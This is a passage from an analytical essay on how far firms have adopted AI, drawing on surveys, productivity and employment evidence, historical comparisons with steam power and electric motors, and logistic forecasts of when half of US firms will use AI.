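The threshold is much less certain because it assumes a ratio of 1. With Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, it falls to between 13% and 8%. At a ratio of 1.9, Anthropic's fourfold speed-up would already be enough to meet the threshold, though a twofold speed-up would still fall well short. The conclusion therefore holds across that range only if staff have overestimated how much AI helps them, which is likely but unproven.

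The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the latest point may have had a larger effect than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July 2026 research note for METR, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

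Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold, but they expect the gap to narrow and consider full automation within the next few years a serious possibility. They see the matter as urgent as much because of the potential consequences as because of the likelihood. They estimate that with expert-level AI, one leading developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Some of the co-authors work for companies trying to build such systems, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in how close the goal appears.

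Forecasters in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025 thought a milder outcome was possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before coding agents became common in AI labs, so their estimates would probably be higher now.

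If the loop becomes strong enough, it may speed up some abilities much more than others. The skills that reinforcement learning improves most easily, such as making a program run faster, are useful in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve very quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at work where success is hard to define or takes months to appear, which includes much of what firms would want to buy it for.

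## How far industry has adopted machine learning

The objection from slow adoption rests on the claim that industry has yet to absorb the machine learning it already has. Published figures vary so widely that they can seem to support or contradict this claim. In autumn 2026 the US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at just under 25%, while Goldman Sachs reported 86% among the small businesses it had surveyed. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations asked different questions of very different groups of firms.

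### Before chatbots

The objection was first made before ChatGPT's release, when the evidence for it was stronger. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, uses a Census Bureau survey that asked several hundred thousand firms about their technology in 2017. The survey covered five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, and about 3% used machine learning.

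When McElheran and colleagues weighted the firms by employment, the share using at least one of the five technologies rose to just over 18%, because most very large firms used at least one. Unlike the unweighted rate, which counts every firm equally, the weighted rate gives the share of employees whose employer uses AI somewhere, whether or not they use it themselves.

Five years after AlexNet, about 97% of American firms did not use machine learning, or did not know that they did. Surveys of firms mostly measure deliberate use. A shop owner whose bank screens card payments for fraud, or whose email provider filters spam, relies on machine learning but would probably say no if asked whether the shop uses it.

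### The Census Bureau's fortnightly question

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, each of which reports every 12 weeks for a year, so new results come out every two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). Only about 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 firms in a panel respond, but their mix of sizes is close to that of firms nationwide, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Allen considers this survey the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI.

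The bureau first asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It kept the question narrow to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Firms also had to decide for themselves what counted. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, gives the example of a business that uses AI only to automate its customer service. Such a business uses AI, but arguably not to produce anything.

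On 17 November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate almost doubled immediately. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that could now report AI in marketing, administration and finance, rather than to a surge in use. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

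| Survey period | What the bureau asked about | Share of US firms answering yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| From November 2025 | AI in any business function | About 17% |
| Two weeks to 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| 5–18 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
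| 19 October – 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |

Growth within each series is still meaningful. Under the first question, the share of firms using AI doubled about every 17 months. Under the second, it rose at a rate that would double it in about 20 months, and more of that rise came after May 2026 than before. Because a share can't exceed 100%, a logistic curve with that ceiling is the better standard of comparison. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. Under both questions, that ratio grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

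By this measure, adoption is still growing, but not rapidly. If it stayed on the same curve, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2028. Adoption may level off well below 100% of firms, in which case growth would start to slow earlier.

The third wording stems from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that from 19 October the bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI". The survey includes a note that SI was formerly called AI. The bureau also replaced its short list of examples with a longer one that includes forecasting, pricing and quality control.

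In the first results under the new wording, the share of firms that said they use AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share that said they do not fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Allen puts the usual share of "do not know" answers in late 2025 at 10–11%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

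The obvious explanation is that the new name confused people. Superintelligence technically means a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, so the owner of a firm that uses a chatbot for invoices might well hesitate. But one survey can't establish this, particularly since each goes to a different panel of firms, and the bureau hasn't explained the rise. The longer list of examples could also have led some firms to say yes, which would hide part of any fall.

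### Large firms and office work

Willison's chart of the Census data, averaged over six surveys to early October 2026, shows AI use rising steeply with size among larger firms. The rate was 27.9% among firms with 50–99 employees, 33.5% among those with 100–249 and 40.7% among those with 250 or more. Size made little difference among firms with fewer than 50 employees. The rates for all four groups were between 21% and 24%, and firms with one to four employees were slightly ahead of those with five to nine. Allen cites research finding that younger firms, which tend to be small, are active users.

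The differences between sectors are about as large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Size and sector reinforce each other. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026), a Census working paper on the winter of 2025–26, found rates of 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

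Manufacturing is well behind professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering. Allen reports that the change of question raised manufacturing's rate by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from just under 5% to about 12%. The rate in professional services rose by only 47%, from about 23% to 33%. Many manufacturers seem to use AI in the office but not on the production line, whereas law and accounting firms sell the work done in their offices.

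### Surveys of executives and workers

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found much higher adoption, with 69% of firms using AI. The figure comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 with help from the countries' central banks. The rate was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains*. Firms most commonly used AI to generate text, followed by creating images and other visual content, and then processing data with machine learning.

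Yotzov and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026. The new version covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), in an article promoting a training course. Both that article and Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, now put the share of firms using AI at 78%. The increase from 69% is a poor measure of growth because the set of countries changed. The survey's UK results are a better measure. In early 2025, 61% of UK firms used AI, according to *High hopes*, a post on the newsletter Klement on Investing, and by January 2026, 71% did.

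Researchers have also asked workers directly. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The polling company Gallup found that 52% of US employees used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023, according to 24 Chasa. Gallup's 52% includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

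Official surveys outside the US give figures much closer to the Census Bureau's. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Among large firms the rate was 55%. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller firms lagged behind larger ones in every country examined. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics put the rate at about 23% in September 2025, up from 9% two years earlier.

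The highest reported adoption rates come from consultants and banks. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index gives the same figure, according to Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption*, an online wiki. Goldman Sachs put adoption among US small businesses at 86%, based on an August 2026 survey of 2,473 owners, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

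### Why the figures run from under 25% to nearly 90%

The table arranges the main results by size.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any of eight listed AI technologies | 20% |
| UK Office for National Statistics, September 2025 | UK firms of all sizes | Some form of AI | About 23% |
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
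| Bonney and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | The same, weighted by employment | AI in a business function | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US workers | Generative AI for their own job | 41% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | US employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 52% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Senior executives in four countries | Some form of AI anywhere in the firm | 69% |
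| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Alumni of its small-business programme | Some use of AI | 86% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Its own survey respondents, many at large companies | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |

Some of the gap comes from how firms are weighted. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Combining these shares with Willison's rates for each size of firm gives two averages from the same answers: about 23% if every firm counts equally, and about 34% if firms count in proportion to their staff.

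Weighting can't explain the rest of the gap with the executives' 78% in the US. The two surveys also differ in who answers and how they interpret the question. Allen suggests that firms may take even the broader version of the Census question to be about substantial use. Some people who fill in the Census form don't know how their colleagues use AI. Senior executives know more, but they may feel pressure to report that their companies use it.

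The comparison with Europe shows how wording affects survey results. The Eurostat survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether firms use them for any business purpose. Only about 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. The St. Louis Fed therefore reasoned that the first Census question had missed most American use. It multiplied the US rate for early 2025 by the European ratio of all AI use to production use, about five to one, which raised the estimate from 7% to 34%.

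The St. Louis Fed concluded that the gap between low adoption by firms and high adoption by workers was "mostly illusory". But when the Census Bureau changed its question, reported adoption rose much less than that reasoning predicted. By October 2025, the European ratio implied that about 45% of American firms used AI for some purpose, but only 17% said so when the bureau asked. The Census figure could still be too low, because a list of eight technologies probably jogs people's memories better than a single general question, but the old wording accounts for only part of the gap.

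A worker survey and a firm survey would give different results even if everyone answered accurately. Suppose there are ten firms, one with 91 employees and nine with one employee each. If 40 people at the large firm use AI and nobody else does, then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. Real firms are less extreme, but the three rates have the same order in the American surveys.

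The selection of respondents affects the highest adoption estimates most. Goldman Sachs surveyed ambitious owners who had sought out and completed its training programme for small businesses, and it cautions that the results don't represent small businesses in general. In McKinsey's survey, more than a third of respondents worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion, which are only a tiny fraction of all firms.

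The low and high figures therefore measure different things. The best available estimate of the share of US businesses that have adopted AI is the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter. The share of people who work somewhere that uses AI is between a third and three-quarters, depending on how much a workplace must use it to be counted.

### How much of the work

These percentages don't show how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one person asks a chatbot for a slogan counts as a user, and so does a firm that forecasts all its orders with machine learning. Bonney and colleagues asked the firms in the Census survey about 15 business functions, and found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing, where 52% of these firms used AI, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. The most common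 tasks were writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

Informal use is also common. Workers used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function at the time. Some staff evidently use AI where their firm has no official use for it, and some firms use AI officially though their workers don't use it in their tasks.

Surveys show that many workers use AI occasionally but far fewer use it regularly. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. *High hopes* puts the share of executives using it for more than five hours at 7%.

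The share of working hours spent using AI comes closest to measuring how deeply workers have adopted it. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. The 0.5–3.5% range in Narayanan's slides comes from their first survey, in 2024. If about 40% of workers account for the 5.7%, the average user spends roughly 14% of working time with AI, or five to six hours in a 40-hour week. Since most users don't use it daily, a minority must spend much more time than that.

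Even working hours are an imperfect measure, because a worker who starts an agent and does something else for three hours adds little to the recorded hours of AI use. As agents become more common, hours of human use could stay flat while the work AI does grows quickly. Few firms were using agents widely by early 2026. The AI Index found that agent deployment was still in single digits in nearly all business functions, according to Business Data Solutions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

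Anthropic measures the depth of adoption with its own usage data. Its Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first report, from February 2025, about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in three-quarters of them. By January 2026 the first figure had reached 49%. The index records actual behaviour rather than what people remember. But a task counts once enough people have used Claude for it, even if most people in the occupation haven't, so the index measures the range of uses better than how common each one is. It also covers only Anthropic's customers, who include an unusual number of programmers.

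Among the enthusiastic owners Goldman Sachs surveyed, only 18% of AI users, or about 15% of all respondents, said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. But they were widening their use. The share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing copy fell from 74% to 65%.

### The slowdown of 2025

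For a few months in the second half of 2025, adoption appeared to have stopped growing. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* set out the evidence. It estimated from the Census data that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. The share of working-age adults who used it at work every day rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, found that AI use among American firms rose sharply to 40% in early 2025 and then leveled off.

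A widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo also showed AI use falling among the largest companies in the Census survey, from about 14% in the summer to 12%. The share of all firms using AI kept rising over that period. It grew by 68% in the year to September, from a little under 6% to nearly 10%, although Allen notes that growth slowed in the second quarter. The survey could show both trends because large companies hardly affect the count of firms but dominate a count weighted by employment.

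Some of the other evidence was shaky even then. A nine-point fall in three months more likely reflects who happened to answer the survey than millions of people giving up AI. The result for daily use depended on the starting month. In Allen's figures from the Real-Time Population Survey, 12% of workers used AI daily in November 2025, up 2.9 percentage points from November 2024.

Growth then resumed. Between August and November 2025, use at work grew faster than in any earlier quarter of that survey. Among companies with 250 or more employees, the group that had worried investors most, the Census rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The change of question had interrupted the series just after the dip, so it is unclear exactly when adoption at large companies began rising again or how long it had paused.

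Firms had also become better at predicting their own AI use. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In late 2023, firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter over that period, but it grew by only 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

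The dip shows the risk of reading too much into two or three surveys, whether they show adoption rising or falling. It is also weak evidence for the objection, since the pause lasted months and the forecast covers ten years. The low depth of use is better evidence, because all the surveys that measure depth agree that it is low, and it stayed low after breadth began growing again.

### The effects that firms report

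In the first version of *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. Slightly more reported no effect on employment. Some of these answers may come from the 31% of firms that didn't use AI. If the question went to every executive, the 11% who reported some effect on productivity amount to about one in six of the firms that did use it. Even so, *High hopes* puts the average productivity gain across all firms at only about 0.3% over three years.

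In the October 2026 revision, executives estimate that AI added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, and they expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three, as Orrell reports. In the first version, they expected a total gain of 1.4% over three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. Expectations have risen somewhat, and so have the reported gains, but the change in countries could account for part of both increases.

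The effects on employment are even smaller. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two times the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their headcount over the previous six months.

| Effect on total employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

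Only about 5% of firms used AI at the first measurement, so the percentages presumably refer to firms that used it. If they referred to all firms, nearly every user would have had to change its headcount. The pattern was almost the same two years later, although models had improved and more firms had adopted AI. This may be partly because most users have added AI to existing jobs. Two-thirds of the users Bonney and colleagues studied used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

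Average effects on employment can hide differences between firms. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions and spent more on the changes that accompanied it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment, but large companies expected to reduce their workforces because of AI while smaller ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical work was shrinking and demand for technical skills was rising.

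Owners and managers report benefits more readily when the question is vaguer. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of those using AI said it had helped their business, and 74% named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. When McKinsey asked about operating profit in 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect, no more than the year before. A manager can sincerely believe that AI saves time without being able to find the saving in the accounts. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed, which is another reason to give more weight to the questions about sales and profit.

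Statistical comparisons between firms and countries are more favourable to AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially. Colajanni found that labour productivity in Europe was higher where AI adoption was higher, and that the link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. Image recognition has been practical since AlexNet, so this somewhat supports the idea that industry still has valuable methods to adopt. But neither result shows that AI raised productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did not help them.

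If AI had already transformed many firms, national statistics should also show the gains. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged that AI had so far had a small effect on American productivity growth, and attributed the recent pickup in that growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

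## How adoption compares with earlier technologies

About a quarter of American firms use AI, nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT and fourteen years after AlexNet. Whether that is slow depends on which earlier technology AI is compared with. Steam engines and electric motors took decades to become common in factories, while personal computers and the internet spread at closer to AI's pace.

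### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Jason Crawford, in the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024), imagines an observer who saw the engine and predicted that steam would one day power factories, ships and carriages. The observer would have been right, but factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a hundred years to appear, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine.

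Inventors spent much of that time improving the engine. Newcomen's machine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone. At first, the best way to run a factory with a steam engine was to pump water upstream and let it flow over a water wheel. Watt and others later produced smooth rotary motion, but even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, and the tractor spread only with the internal combustion engine in the early twentieth century.

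In 1869, a century after Watt patented his steam engine, water wheels and turbines still supplied 48% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). Steam's share rose to 81% over the next thirty years, but factories had slightly more water power in 1909 than in 1869. Steam overtook water because factory owners chose it for nearly all their new capacity.

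The number of horses also rose at first. An American farm census of 1860 recorded an "extraordinary increase" and attributed it partly to the railways. Trains carried goods between towns, and horses had to haul the extra freight to and from the stations.

### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known comparison between electricity and computing is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (David, 1990), in which the Stanford economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. He thought an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as History News Network recounts. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the power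 capacity driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

Devine gives the shares of factory power capacity at ten-year intervals. The small remainder in later years is mostly internal combustion engines and steam turbines.

| Year | Water | Steam engines | Electric motors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1869 | 48% | 52% | – |
| 1879 | 36% | 64% | – |
| 1889 | 21% | 78% | Under 1% |
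| 1899 | 13% | 81% | 5% |
| 1909 | 7% | 65% | 25% |
| 1919 | 3% | 39% | 53% |
| 1929 | 1% | 16% | 78% |

Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, so motors took about 35 years to reach half of capacity. As with water power, the older technology kept growing for part of that time. Between 1899 and 1909, the capacity of steam engines that drove machines directly grew by half, even as motors' share of total capacity rose from 5% to 25%.

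### Why factories had to be rebuilt

A typical steam-powered factory had one central engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

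Early users of electricity kept the shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. In the 1890s some factories switched to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A manager could then shut down one department while the others kept working. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

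Factories gained much more from *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building. The engineer F. B. Crocker said in 1901 that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so his figures may be too high, but even a small part of such a gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

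An owner who bought motors for an old building got only part of this benefit. Unit drive was also expensive because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once and could share a motor with less capacity than their separate motors combined. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

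David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow electrification of factories before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations and connected their networks. In the investment boom of the 1920s, firms built single-storey plants designed for unit drive. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

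Motors already supplied half of factory power when this surge began, so the big gains came late in their adoption. Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which David and Wright consider essential to explaining the surge.

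*Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, a study of electrification in urban transit, printing and paper-making, puts more weight on engineering problems. It finds that the delays were long because motors were hard to apply to particular jobs, and that electrification generally went quickly once someone had found a workable solution. If so, many owners were waiting for a motor that could do the job rather than for their old factory to wear out.

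### The case for decades

Crawford concludes from such cases that large technical transitions take decades or centuries. The first version of a technology is good enough for only a few uses. Engineers then have to make it more powerful, efficient and reliable, and its users have to redesign whole systems around it. He expects AI to greatly raise economic growth eventually, but guesses that the transition will take decades.

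Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, also find that breakthroughs take decades to affect the whole economy. They emphasise that a technology needs complementary investment, meaning other spending and changes, before it brings a return, and that firms can't make all of this investment themselves. Cars, for example, needed public roads, and helped the suburbs to grow only after local governments had written zoning codes for new housing.

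The historical pattern is convincing, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate how many decades to expect. Crawford himself notes that each great transition was faster than the one before, with agriculture taking thousands of years to spread and industry taking centuries. His dates also combine delays in invention with delays in adoption. Most of the century between Newcomen's engine and the first locomotive was a delay in invention, since nobody could have bought a locomotive in 1750. For electric motors, more of the delay was in adoption, because unit drive existed before 1900 but most factories didn't use it for another twenty years.

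AI could shorten the delay in invention without shortening the delay in adoption. In October 2024, Crawford listed AI's poor memory and weak planning among the reasons to expect a gradual transition. Coding agents now plan and complete tasks that would take a person hours, so developers have made progress on those problems in two years. But rebuilding a firm around AI may still take as long as it did with earlier technologies.

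### Arrival across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, though the lag varied greatly between countries and between technologies, and was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the sample to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones. It found an average lag of 41 years, which had also shortened over time.

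These lags measure when a technology reaches a country, not how long firms there take to absorb it. In the model, use of a technology follows roughly the same curve everywhere. If the technology arrives late, the whole curve moves to the right, and the size of that move is the adoption lag. Comin's later work with Martí Mestieri, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), also lets the curve move up or down, to represent how intensively a country uses the technology once it has arrived. In logarithms, the use of a technology in a country at time *t* is then

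*f*(*t* − *D*) + *a*

where *f* is the common curve, *D* the adoption lag and *a* the intensity of use. A country can have a short lag and still use the technology very little. On average, the working paper found, intensity in developing economies was about half (53%) of that in advanced ones.

Generative AI must be one of the fastest technologies on record to arrive in new countries, because people in most countries could open ChatGPT in a browser within months of its release. We can infer little from this about adoption in American factories and offices, which get most new technologies early anyway. The 47-year average is also a poor basis for predicting when AI will be widely used, because it includes many old technologies and many poor countries, and it covers only the wait before a technology arrives in a country, leaving out the time it then takes to spread.

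### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, compared how quickly people adopted generative AI, the personal computer (PC) and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. For generative AI, that was ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18–64 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached only 20% after two years, and the PC had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

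Generative AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. In an earlier working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, uses data up to late 2024 and finds that it spread faster than the PC. By then, 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday.

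A common objection is that generative AI had a head start. PCs and the internet cost more and required more infrastructure, as The Decoder notes in its report on the survey. In the early 1980s, an office that wanted a PC had to buy an expensive machine, find software for it and teach someone to use it. ChatGPT was free in 2022, and its rapid spread depended on the computers and internet connections that offices already had after decades of investment.

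The objection explains why generative AI spread quickly, but doesn't make the spread less real. The next AI system will be able to use the same computers and networks, so the advantage should last. The objection does weaken any inference from quick early use to quick economic effects, because a firm that bought PCs in 1984 had spent money on them and trained its staff, while many of the people who had used a chatbot by 2024 had spent only a few minutes on it.

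There is a similar gap in how often people use generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed were using it in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

### When half of firms would use AI

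The Census Bureau's figures allow a rough forecast of the share of firms that will use AI. When the bureau first asked about AI in any business function, in November 2025, 17.3% of firms used it. By early October 2026, 46 weeks later, the share was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate, which can be calculated from two surveys.

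- In November 2025 the ratio was 0.173 / 0.827 = 0.209.
- In October 2026 it was 0.246 / 0.754 = 0.326, or 1.56 times as high.
- The 46 weeks are 0.88 years, so the growth rate is ln(1.56) / 0.88 = 0.504 a year.
- Half of firms use AI when the ratio is 1, which takes ln(1 / 0.326) / 0.504 = 2.2 years.
- Nine in ten use it when the ratio is 9, which takes ln(9 / 0.326) / 0.504 = 6.6 years.

The halfway point is again around the end of 2028, and adoption reaches 90% by about spring 2033. But many small firms may never have much reason to use AI. If adoption levels off at *L* instead of 100%, the same method works with the ratio *p* / (*L* − *p*), where *p* is the share of firms using AI.

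| Ceiling | Years until half of all firms use AI | Years until adoption reaches 90% of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of firms | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | Never | 2.1 |

All four curves pass through the same two survey results, so those results can't show which ceiling is right. Adoption is nearly complete if the ceiling is low, but most of it is still to come if the ceiling is high.

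The projected dates also depend on which period the growth rate comes from. The U.S. Census Bureau reported that use "hovered between 17% and 20%" from December 2025 to early May 2026, and growth was faster after that. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, use would reach 50% in late 2029 at the growth rate up to early May, or in summer 2028 at the rate since then.

Weighting firms by employment gives an earlier date. If the 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* grew at the same logistic rate of 0.504 a year, half of workers would have an employer that uses AI by about mid-2027.

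The calculation is much less reliable for depth. If the share of American working hours spent using generative AI kept growing as it did in the nine months to August 2025, on a curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach half in 2031 and 90% in 2036. The ceiling is surely lower, since many jobs involve hours of physical work or conversation in which a chatbot is no use.

Such forecasts are fragile, as those for daily use show. At the growth rate in Mint's nearly flat figures, it would take another 42 years for half of working-age adults to use generative AI at work every day. At the rate in Allen's figures, half of workers would do so in a little over six years. Both sets come from the same survey, so most of the difference is probably noise.

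### Breadth, depth and the starting date

AI's breadth is growing quickly by historical standards. Some counts have already passed the halfway mark that the Census figures put at the end of 2028. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. It uses data from the payment-card company Ramp, whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm. Among workers, about 55% say they use AI on the job, according to Census data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*

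Electric motors' share of factory power capacity measures how much of the work they did, so it is fairer to compare it with how much workers use AI than with how many firms have adopted it. By that standard, AI is at an early stage. Workers used AI for 5.7% of their hours in 2025, close to the 5% of factory power that motors supplied in 1899, though an hour of work with a chatbot and a unit of horsepower are only loosely comparable.

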